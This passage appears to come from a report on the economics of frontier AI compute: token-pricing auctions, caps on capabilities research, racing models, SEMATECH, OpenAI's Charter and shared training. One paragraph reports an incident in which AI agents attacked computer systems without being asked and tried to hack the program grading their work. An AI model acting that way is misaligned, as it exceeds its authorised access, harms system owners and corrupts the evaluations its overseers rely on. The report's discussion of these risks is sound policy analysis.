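These markets differ from the real one in important ways. Providers can change how much compute they use but not their price per token, so they can't win customers by cutting prices. They can also always get more compute at the same cost, whereas in a shortage, a lab that uses extra tokens on one customer has fewer to sell to others, so longer answers don't necessarily bring in more money. None of the simulated models was close to the frontier. The experiments show that the waste can be substantial, but they don't estimate how large it is at frontier labs.

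### Paying for better answers instead of more tokens

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose that providers compete in an auction for each task. The customer gives a platform some sample questions, and each provider offers a level of quality and a price. The platform chooses the provider whose quality is worth the most after subtracting its price. The customer then pays an amount that leaves them as well off as the second-best offer would have.

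The winner's asking price doesn't affect its payment, so each provider does best by asking for a price equal to its cost. The payment rises with the value of the winner's answers but not with the compute it uses, so each provider also does best by choosing the amount of compute that gives the largest total benefit.

In the two-provider example, the first provider would win with its low setting. Its answer is worth $1.40, and the second-best offer would leave the customer with 50 cents of benefit, so the customer pays 90 cents. The total benefit is $1.15, the most possible, so the auction removes the waste. But it doesn't stop a dominant provider from keeping the savings. Here the provider's profit rises from 25 cents to 65, while the customer's benefit falls from 55 cents to 50.

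Customers did better in both simulated markets, as the table shows. The amounts are for 1,000 questions.

| | Nine models: market | Nine models: auction | Reasoning models: market | Reasoning models: auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.20 | $0.32 | $0.18 | $0.30 |
| Left for customers | $5.50 | $7.10 | $7.10 | $7.30 |
| Providers' profit | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| Total benefit | $5.80 | $7.30 | $7.10 | $7.40 |

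With nine models, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to two and raised the total benefit by about 25%. That exceeds the 19% gain from choosing the right compute alone, because the auction also sends every customer to the provider that can create the most benefit. Providers' profits fell in that market but tripled in the market with reasoning models, where the winner had a larger lead over its closest rival.

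The platform would have to check the quality of the answers, which is easier for a program that either runs or fails than for legal advice. Providers might also collude to make weak offers, because the second-best offer determines what the winner receives. Labs with the largest mark-ups may have little reason to take part, unless the platform attracts customers they couldn't reach otherwise.

The auction addresses a problem that arises when customers pay by the token, as most of Anthropic's business customers do. Flat monthly subscriptions create the opposite incentive, because every extra token costs the lab money without adding revenue. A lab could therefore use too much compute on a company's questions and too little on a subscriber's, even if it gave serving as a whole the share of compute a planner would choose.

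## Should compute be moved from research to serving for the sake of safety?

Moving compute from research to serving could make AI safer if the main danger comes from how capable models become, and if labs outside the arrangement don't catch up. Leaders of several AI companies now say they favour slower progress. In November 2026, two researchers proposed a cap on the share of compute that labs use to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay more capable models by a year.

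### How danger changes the planner's answer

The planner in the 12-unit market ignored harm from AI. Suppose each unit of training causes an expected harm of 2 to people outside the lab, because stronger models can do more damage.

| Training | Serving | Value to customers | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 14.7 | 2.7 |

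The planner would train with about 2 units instead of 4. A lab that doesn't pay for the harm would still use 4.

This result depends on the harm growing with training. If every answer instead did damage worth 10% of its value, all the values in the third column would fall by 10%, and 4 units of training would still be best. Misuse, such as cyberattacks, depends on both how capable a model is and how many people can use it. Moving compute to serving could therefore reduce some kinds of harm and increase others.

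A lab bears part of the harm from an accident, but it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a new model would earn a lab $20 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it goes ahead. The planner would go ahead only if the model were worth at least another $30 billion to people other than the lab, which is possible because labs capture only part of the value of their research.

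### Why racing teams take fewer precautions

Competition can make this worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

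A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. With n teams, the precautions in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1, are:

| What teams know | Precautions |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | μ ÷ (n × e) |
| Only their own ability | c ÷ (n × e − e + 1) |
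| Everyone's ability | The leader's lead over the second team ÷ e |

In the last case, the second team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference has to be larger than the leader's lead. If the leader is far ahead, overtaking it would be so dangerous that the second team prefers to lose, so the leader can take more precautions. When the two are nearly level, the leader has to drop most of its precautions to stay in front.

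The next table applies these formulas with μ at 2 and e at 1. It shows the average chance of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody's ability known | Own ability known | Everyone's ability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is generally more likely when there are more teams or when teams know more, but both patterns have exceptions. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams face a 56% risk if they know only their own ability, compared with 42% if they also know each other's. When enmity is very low and teams know only their own ability, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field tends to be more able and takes more precautions.

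Less enmity between teams greatly reduces the risks. With three teams and μ at 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the three risks to 0%, 25% and 32%. Teams that share in each other's success have less reason to rush, which is one argument for joint projects.

The teams would all gain from an agreement to take more precautions. When three teams know nobody's ability and e is 1, each takes precautions of 0.67. If all three raised them to 1, each would still win a third of the time, and the disaster risk would disappear. But any one team could then improve its chances of winning by cutting its precautions a little.

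Frontier labs can judge each other's ability fairly well from released models, and their leads are short, so they look most like the teams in the last column. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a single race with one winner, while the present AI market has several, so the percentages aren't estimates of the real danger. Their explanation of why a lab might cut corners, even if it would prefer that everyone went slowly, still applies.

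### Amodei's call for slower progress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about commercial pressure in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first of the two reasons he gave for slowing down is that AI has begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer.

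The second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

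Amodei's essay calls for companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and for outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. Anthropic committed to the first of three steps, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

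Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Today's models are more informative, so an extra year or two of safety research could be worth much more.

An outside assessment supports the claim that progress has sped up. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in November as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

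Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives push companies towards danger, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A leading company could benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

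Amodei has since asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more influence over how others behave, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

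### A cap on capabilities research

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project turned the general idea of pacing into a rule about compute. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. Their example, which doesn't describe any particular lab, looks like this:

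| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations that the lab trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap would limit the total of the first two rows, which falls from 66% to 20%. Safety research gets more compute as well as more time.

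Compute for serving grows 2.7-fold in this example. A lab might not have enough customers to use it all at current prices, but it could cut prices, raise usage limits or let models reason for longer. If demand quadrupled every year, it would fill the extra capacity in under nine months.

Some people who want AI to advance quickly also like this part of the idea. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move compute from research to inference, and that the investor David Sacks has argued for spending more compute on good products. A lab whose research is going badly gives up little by agreeing to do less of it, and Leicht adds that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

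Capping the share of compute that labs use for capabilities research rewards them for buying more chips. Under a 15% limit, a lab can run one more rack of this research if it also runs 5.7 more racks for other purposes. The lab with the most chips can still do the most research.

### Where a delay of a year could come from

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (their term for runaway progress driven by AI itself) by a year. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute is growing and how heavily progress depends on it.

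A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 15% divides it by 4.4. If a lab's total compute quadruples each year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending has grown, its research compute returns to its old level after 13 months. It then stays 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. If total compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, the lag would be 19 months.

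The delay could be shorter if the explosion is close. Suppose it would otherwise happen in a year, and compute quadruples annually. If progress is proportional to research compute, the cap delays the explosion by 11 months.

Researchers' work matters too. Tadepalli uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this formula, if labour stays the same, the cap roughly halves the speed of progress and causes a delay of about seven months. But AI agents now do some of the labour, and running them on capabilities research counts towards the cap. The cap would therefore reduce their work too, which would lengthen the delay.

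These calculations leave out how stronger models speed up the research that produces the next ones, but they show that a delay of a year is plausible under simple assumptions. They also show why the benefit doesn't keep growing. The cap puts research about a year behind, but research can still grow as fast as the lab's supply of chips.

Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

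### What counts as capabilities research?

Any cap needs a rule for which work it covers. Dean and Larsen count compute used for any work that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the lab to help with any of these.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The limit should still do so when companies change or relabel their work to avoid it. And the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases, even if they disagree about how useful a particular activity is.

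Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety and to keep serving customers. Serving customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

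They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also care little about activities that use hardly any compute. A researcher's idea for a better algorithm may be extremely valuable, but the definition would cover it only when someone used a lot of compute to test it.

Suppose a safety team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model less likely to do something its users didn't want, but also more useful for writing code. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the project counts as capabilities research. A lab with a tight cap would then have to choose between this project and ordinary work on improving its next model, and commercial pressure favours the ordinary work. Counting such projects towards the cap makes the cap harder to weaken, but it can discourage some of the safety work that the delay is supposed to allow.

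### How far can outsiders trust the figures?

A disclosure helps only if other labs and the public believe it. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing one every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, the auditor's unresolved questions and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab classified as not advancing capabilities. They recommend publishing it where false statements are punished, such as in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later in the company's financial reports.

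Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough if labs have strong reasons to understate their research, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab reporting 15% under a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows, and the same error would exceed a lower cap by a larger percentage.

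Secrecy is a further difficulty. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement without seeing much of the evidence. Auditors of compute would probably ask for the same trust.

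Shares of compute are less sensitive than training methods, and Anthropic has already published some of its own. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about rivals often makes teams less careful. Disclosure without a cap could have the same effect if a lab learned that a rival was putting more compute into research and did the same. Under an agreed cap, the same information could reassure labs that their rivals are keeping to it.

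### Do better algorithms defeat a cap?

Labs can make models more capable without using more compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

This is a serious problem for rules that apply only to large training runs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold at that level could miss powerful models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

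Better algorithms would weaken a cap on all capabilities research less than a cap on final training runs alone, because labs use compute to find those algorithms and the broader cap would cover these experiments too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which could be true even if better algorithms produced most of the recent gains.

Tadepalli makes this case with METR's estimates. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's speed-up over the past year to AI. But a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and once Tadepalli accounts for that, AI's share falls below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling research compute makes progress 87% faster even if labour stays the same. That would nearly explain a doubling in speed, if Anthropic's research compute grew as fast as its total spending on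 compute.

The exponents in the formula are uncertain, so we can't tell from it how much a cap would slow a lab down. If compute's exponent were 0.2, dividing research compute by 4.4 would slow progress by only 26%. Still, a lab that has to test its ideas on chips can't avoid the cap just by having better ideas.

Training that needs little compute is more worrying at labs that nobody monitors. Some plans for international agreements would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN argues that Anthropic's numbers undermine these plans, because much smaller clusters may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the numbers cover most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Even if they did, labs that follow will eventually be able to train equally strong models with less.

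### Limits on models instead of compute

Some proposals would limit the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average prediction error. Labs would agree not to train a model with a loss below the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal.

A limit of this kind would apply however the lab achieved the result, so better algorithms couldn't get around it the way they can get around a limit on operations. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable model.

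In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support Pachocki's idea but prefer other methods. They think further post-training of today's pretrained models may already be enough to produce an AI better than human researchers. Labs could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in a large run. Those discoveries might leak to others, or let a lab jump ahead as soon as the limit ended.

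Leicht divides pacing into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that labs must meet before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress. He thinks a lasting policy needs all three in turn. Leicht likes that compute is easy to measure but considers input limits fairly easy to game. Still, labs can start with a compute cap straight away, before anyone agrees on how to measure danger or speed.

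### Could more serving speed up research later?

Serving earns money that labs can spend on research. A lab with 100 racks that followed Dean and Larsen's example would raise serving from 19 racks to 51. If falling prices halved the revenue per rack, the lab's revenue would still rise by 34%. If it used the extra money to buy 34 more racks, the 20% cap would let it use about 27 racks for capabilities research, still far fewer than the original 66. But if the cap ended and the lab returned to its old split, it would have 88 racks for capabilities research.

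Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that labs could later move compute back from serving to research, causing a spike in progress. They reply that this is a reason to reject a cap only if the spike does more harm than the extra time does good. Governments could also lift the cap gradually or never lift it. This reply is reasonable for a legally binding cap, but a voluntary one seems more likely to end suddenly, for instance when one lab decides that a rival is cheating.

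Customers also supply useful training data, such as difficult programming tasks and corrections to the model's mistakes. Dean and Larsen therefore count the compute for any conversation that a lab trains on, or rewrites and then trains on, as part of its capabilities total. This discourages labs from using serving as a source of data. But the rule counts only the compute used to produce the conversation, and a short correction from an expert could be worth far more to a lab than that amount suggests.

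### What if other labs catch up?

Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, or about eight points on Epoch AI's index. If a cap halved the American labs' rate of progress while Chinese labs continued to gain 14 points a year, the gap would shrink to about one point after 12 months.

That is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders and should slow down when the leaders do. But followers would also have more time to train on existing models' answers, as MiniMax did with Claude, and serving more people could make this copying harder to spot.

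A shrinking lead can be dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a lab that slows down and sees an outsider approaching may become less careful. The best case for slowing down while ahead is that the leader uses its lead for safety work before losing it. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate while continuing to limit chip exports, which would make it harder for Chinese labs to close the gap.

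Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the president might limit progress even without a deal with China. The lead is seven months, which could allow for some delay, but perhaps not the full year that Dean and Larsen expect from their cap. If a cap covered only some American labs, their uncapped American rivals would catch up sooner than China would, since American labs are often only a few months apart.

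### The cost of waiting

Slower progress also delays the good that stronger models could do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people with such a disease, a year's delay can mean dying before the cure arrives.

A rough calculation gives the improvement in safety needed to justify a delay. If a planner discounts future benefits by 3% a year, receiving all the benefits of advanced AI a year later makes them worth about 3% less, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing those benefits altogether by more than about 3 percentage points. At a discount rate of 10%, it would have to reduce the chance by about 9 points. A planner who gave extra weight to people who would die during the delay would require a larger reduction.

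Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 20%, and a year of safety research would reduce it by a quarter, to 15%. The delay would be worthwhile at the lower discount rate but not at the higher one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the risk or the reduction. People who think disaster is very unlikely will usually reject the delay, while those who think it is likely should want it if the year produces useful safety work.

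Customers lose less when compute is moved to serving than when the chips sit idle. Labs have already trained their current models, so more people could use them immediately, or use them for longer tasks. The losses would come later, because customers would wait longer for better models. In the 12-unit market, training with 2 units instead of 4 reduces the value to customers by only 12%, because the extra serving makes up for much of the loss in quality.

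## Could labs share training instead of repeating it?

Labs could avoid a lot of repeated work by sharing, but they would probably use much of the saved compute to train larger models. How much they save depends on what they share. In the rough range calculated earlier, overlapping final runs account for only about 7% of the five largest labs' research compute. If half of the other labs' experiments are also repeats, they account for another 32%.

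| Arrangement | Work it could save | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing a rival's model | The final run and the experiments behind it | The owner, if the licence strengthens a competitor |
| Building on open weights | Pretraining and the experiments behind it | Labs that sell similar models |
| Publishing methods and failures | Experiments and dead ends | The lab that gives up its head start |
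| Joint research venture | Experiments and dead ends; final runs only if members train together | Labs left outside |
| Merger | All three | Customers, through higher prices |
| One public project | All three, if labs close their own programmes | The labs' shareholders |

### Licences and open weights

Suppose a company will spend $500 million to train a model as good as a rival's unless it can license the rival's model. The rival will lose the same customers either way, so both companies gain from a licence at any fee below $500 million. But the rival has a reason to refuse if the licence would bring in a competitor sooner, or one that couldn't have trained the model itself. This reason is often strong at the frontier, where a lead of a few months is worth a lot. The buyer may hesitate too, because using a licensed model doesn't teach its researchers how to make the next one.

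Open weights avoid most of this bargaining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built two models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the first, Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. It started from the same version of Kimi, but Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

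Without Moonshot's Kimi model, Cursor would have needed about 18% more compute for Composer 2.5, plus compute for experiments to find a training recipe as good as Moonshot's. Those experiments could have used more compute than the training run. If final runs took 10% of Moonshot's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Moonshot used nine units of compute on other research for each unit it used on final training.

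*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering for a fraction of the price. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the most likely losers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and described it as part of an authorised commercial partnership, so it may have earned something from it.

Open weights help frontier labs less, because the best open models are usually some months behind those labs' own. Cursor also needed a model for only one kind of work. A lab that wants to lead in many fields would still have to pretrain its own.

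### Publishing methods and failures

Labs keep their failed approaches secret to protect a head start, and a lab that published its own would get nothing in return unless its rivals published theirs too.

Suppose two labs could each save $60 million by reading about the other's failures, and each would lose $40 million by revealing its own. If both publish, each gains $20 million. If only one publishes, it loses $40 million and the other gains $60 million. Each lab is better off keeping quiet whatever the other does, so they need a contract or an outside body to enforce the exchange. Even then, a lab could share only its uninformative failures, and the other lab would find that hard to detect.

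Publishing research also helps labs that nobody monitors, so a planner worried about dangerous models might accept some repeated experiments to keep the most powerful methods from spreading.

### When does cooperation lead to more research?

Rivals could instead plan their research together while still competing for customers. This could let them cut duplication, but *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows that whether they do less research overall depends on how much each firm's research helps the other.

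Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. An amount of research x lowers a firm's own cost per unit by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. The research costs γx²/2, so twice as much costs four times as much. The price is a minus b times the total amount sold, and each unit costs A to make before any research. The first firm then sells:

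q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] ÷ 3b

The last term is the effect of the second firm's research on the first firm. That research lowers the first firm's costs, but it also makes the second firm a stronger competitor. If β is above 0.5, the cost reduction outweighs the added competition, and the first firm gains. The second firm ignores this gain when it decides alone, whereas firms deciding together count it and do more research. If β is below 0.5, the first firm loses customers on balance, and firms deciding together do less research because they count that loss.

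The next table shows the results of the model's formulas with a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. "Research" means the amount by which each firm lowers its own unit cost.

| Arrangement | Research, 20% spillover | Price | Research, 80% spillover | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide separately | 11.4 | 124 | 7.6 | 124 |
| Joint decisions on research only | 7.2 | 128 | 12.2 | 119 |
| Joint decisions on research and sales | 8.2 | 145 | 14.1 | 137 |
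| Social planner | 18.3 | 78 | 37.8 | 32 |

Firms that plan research together do 61% more of it when spillovers are large, which lowers the price, but 36% less when spillovers are small, which raises it. Firms that also coordinate their sales, as they would after a merger, charge the most in both cases. The original paper ranked a merger above separate firms on research when spillovers are small, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed that ranking in an erratum. The planner always wants more research than the firms do, but doesn't count any harm from the product.

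In this model, cooperating firms agree only on how much research to do. They share nothing beyond what leaks anyway, so the model leaves out the saving from ending duplication. If they pooled all their results, the spillover β would be 1. In the example, two firms that pooled results and set their budgets together would each lower their unit cost by 28.6, compared with 13.6 for separate firms with a 20% spillover. If each firm chose its own contribution to the pool, the cut would be only 12.5, because each would rely on the other to pay. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes the same contrast in later models. A joint AI project would therefore need fixed contributions as well as open access to the results.

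Nobody has measured β for AI labs. Rivals soon match abilities they have seen in a released model, which suggests large spillovers, but labs keep many of their methods secret. The erratum suggests that general, early-stage research spills over more than work on a specific product. Joint work on basic training methods might then increase research, while an agreement covering the models labs sell might reduce it.

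### What happened at SEMATECH

In 1987, American chip makers who were worried about Japanese competition formed SEMATECH, a joint venture to improve manufacturing methods. It had 14 members and a budget of about $200 million a year, almost half of it from the US government. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from member firms for six to 30 months. SEMATECH couldn't sell chips, and its members remained free to do their own research.

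Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of the venture's purpose. Members' total research spending should rise if the venture committed them to research that also helped other firms, and fall if it let them share work they would otherwise have repeated.

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, using a sample of 71 firms that included six of the 14 members. They found that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, after allowing for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and changes that affected the whole industry. Using a reduction of 1.4 points, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research, including their contributions to SEMATECH. That was about 9% of what the sampled industry would otherwise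 have spent in 1991.

The government's contribution of up to $100 million a year offsets perhaps a third of that saving. The method also shows only how members changed compared with non-members, so the estimate doesn't account for any effect SEMATECH had on non-members' spending. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell whether members became more productive.

Flamm and Wang later reexamined the data and found substantial errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. With the labels corrected, one estimate that gave large firms more weight was 1.5 percentage points, close to the figure behind the $300 million. The matching estimate that weighted all firms equally was 0.01 points, which Irwin and Klenow had printed as 1.04. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors.

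Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained unstable. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH somewhat reduced its members' research spending. The 9% estimate is therefore weak evidence about the chip industry and even weaker evidence about AI.

The members' own spending is more convincing evidence that they found SEMATECH's work worthwhile, since they paid more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. But three members had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers. Small firms also objected to the minimum fee and to lending out their best engineers. AI labs would face similar disputes about what to research and who should send staff.

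### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI's stated reason was the danger of a late race without time for safety precautions, according to the clause as reproduced in the policy database AGORA.

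The trigger would come early enough to save a lot of money. If a lab's spending triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending roughly has, the final two years account for 89% of its total spending on the race.

The promise once had firmer legal support. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has pointed out that an earlier operating agreement put OpenAI's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. Delaware made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). OpenAI also agreed, in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), to publish the Charter as a description of those principles.

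In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted this as keeping the promise. But it added that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind OpenAI legally, and it isn't there. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but changes to the Charter aren't on the list.

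In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the promise. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman's post doesn't withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI's agreements with the two states still refer to it. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and describe how it would keep it.

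Even a binding version would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success. When several labs have models of similar ability, each can believe it is ahead. The Charter also doesn't specify whether assistance means chips, researchers or methods. OpenAI's directors do have some freedom to act, because on safety and security matters they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, but it is unclear whether leaving a race counts as one of those matters.

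### A "CERN for AI"

Some people propose a "CERN for AI", a public project that would train frontier models and share the results among its members. It is named after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of particle accelerators. The project could avoid repeating final training runs, experiments and dead ends, but only if the labs closed their own programmes. If they kept training their own models, the project would be one more competitor, and adding a sixth programme as large as Google DeepMind's would raise the upper bound on duplication from 72% to 78%.

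The European Commission has used the comparison with CERN for more modest plans. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies and researchers would share. Users of a shared data centre could still each train a similar model. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, with €107 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every day in the third quarter of 2026. None of the leading models of late 2026 came from a joint public project.

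SEMATECH's history suggests that companies from different countries can do joint research, but that it can take years to bring them together. It turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, began working with foreign firms in 1995 and became International SEMATECH at the end of the decade. By 2003 it had eight American and five foreign members. The foreign firms joined after American chip makers had recovered from the crisis that led to the venture. A joint AI project between American and Chinese labs would have to begin while each country still feared falling behind the other.

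### What could go wrong with a shared model?

If labs shared one model, society would lose some independent attempts, which are valuable when nobody knows which method will work. Sharing could also spread one mistake to everyone. If, say, each model has a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw that testing misses, there is a 2% chance that every lab using the shared model has that flaw.

| | At least one lab has the flaw | Every lab has the flaw |
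|---|---|---|
| Five independent models | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| One shared model | 2% | 2% |

Sharing training is safer if a single flawed model could cause a disaster, since there are fewer chances for one to appear. It is more dangerous if people need a sound model to replace one that fails. Separately trained models share many of their errors, so both differences would be smaller than if their errors were independent.

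A single frontier project could also concentrate power, because whoever ran it could decide who got access and at what price. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent such concentration, drives progress and gives people choice. They run a company that would lose from a public monopoly, but their concern about power is reasonable. Labs could limit that power by sharing a pretrained model and competing in post-training and serving, much as SEMATECH's members shared manufacturing methods and sold rival chips.

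Competition law can permit that kind of arrangement. Since 1984, the National Cooperative Research Act has given registered research ventures in the United States a partial exemption from antitrust law. SEMATECH's members reportedly made at least 75% of the American industry's chip sales, so a large combined share doesn't necessarily disqualify a venture. The exemption is for joint research, and labs that used their meetings to fix prices or divide customers would still break the law. A merger of leading labs would be harder to defend because it would also end competition between them for customers.

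### Would labs train less?

In the 12-unit market, having one lab do all the training doubled the value to customers but didn't reduce the total compute used for training.

Cursor's experience supports this. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi, a free base model. For every unit of compute used to train Kimi, Cursor added about 3 of its own for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5, nearly twice as much. According to Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor also announced a partnership with SpaceXAI that would give it much more compute.

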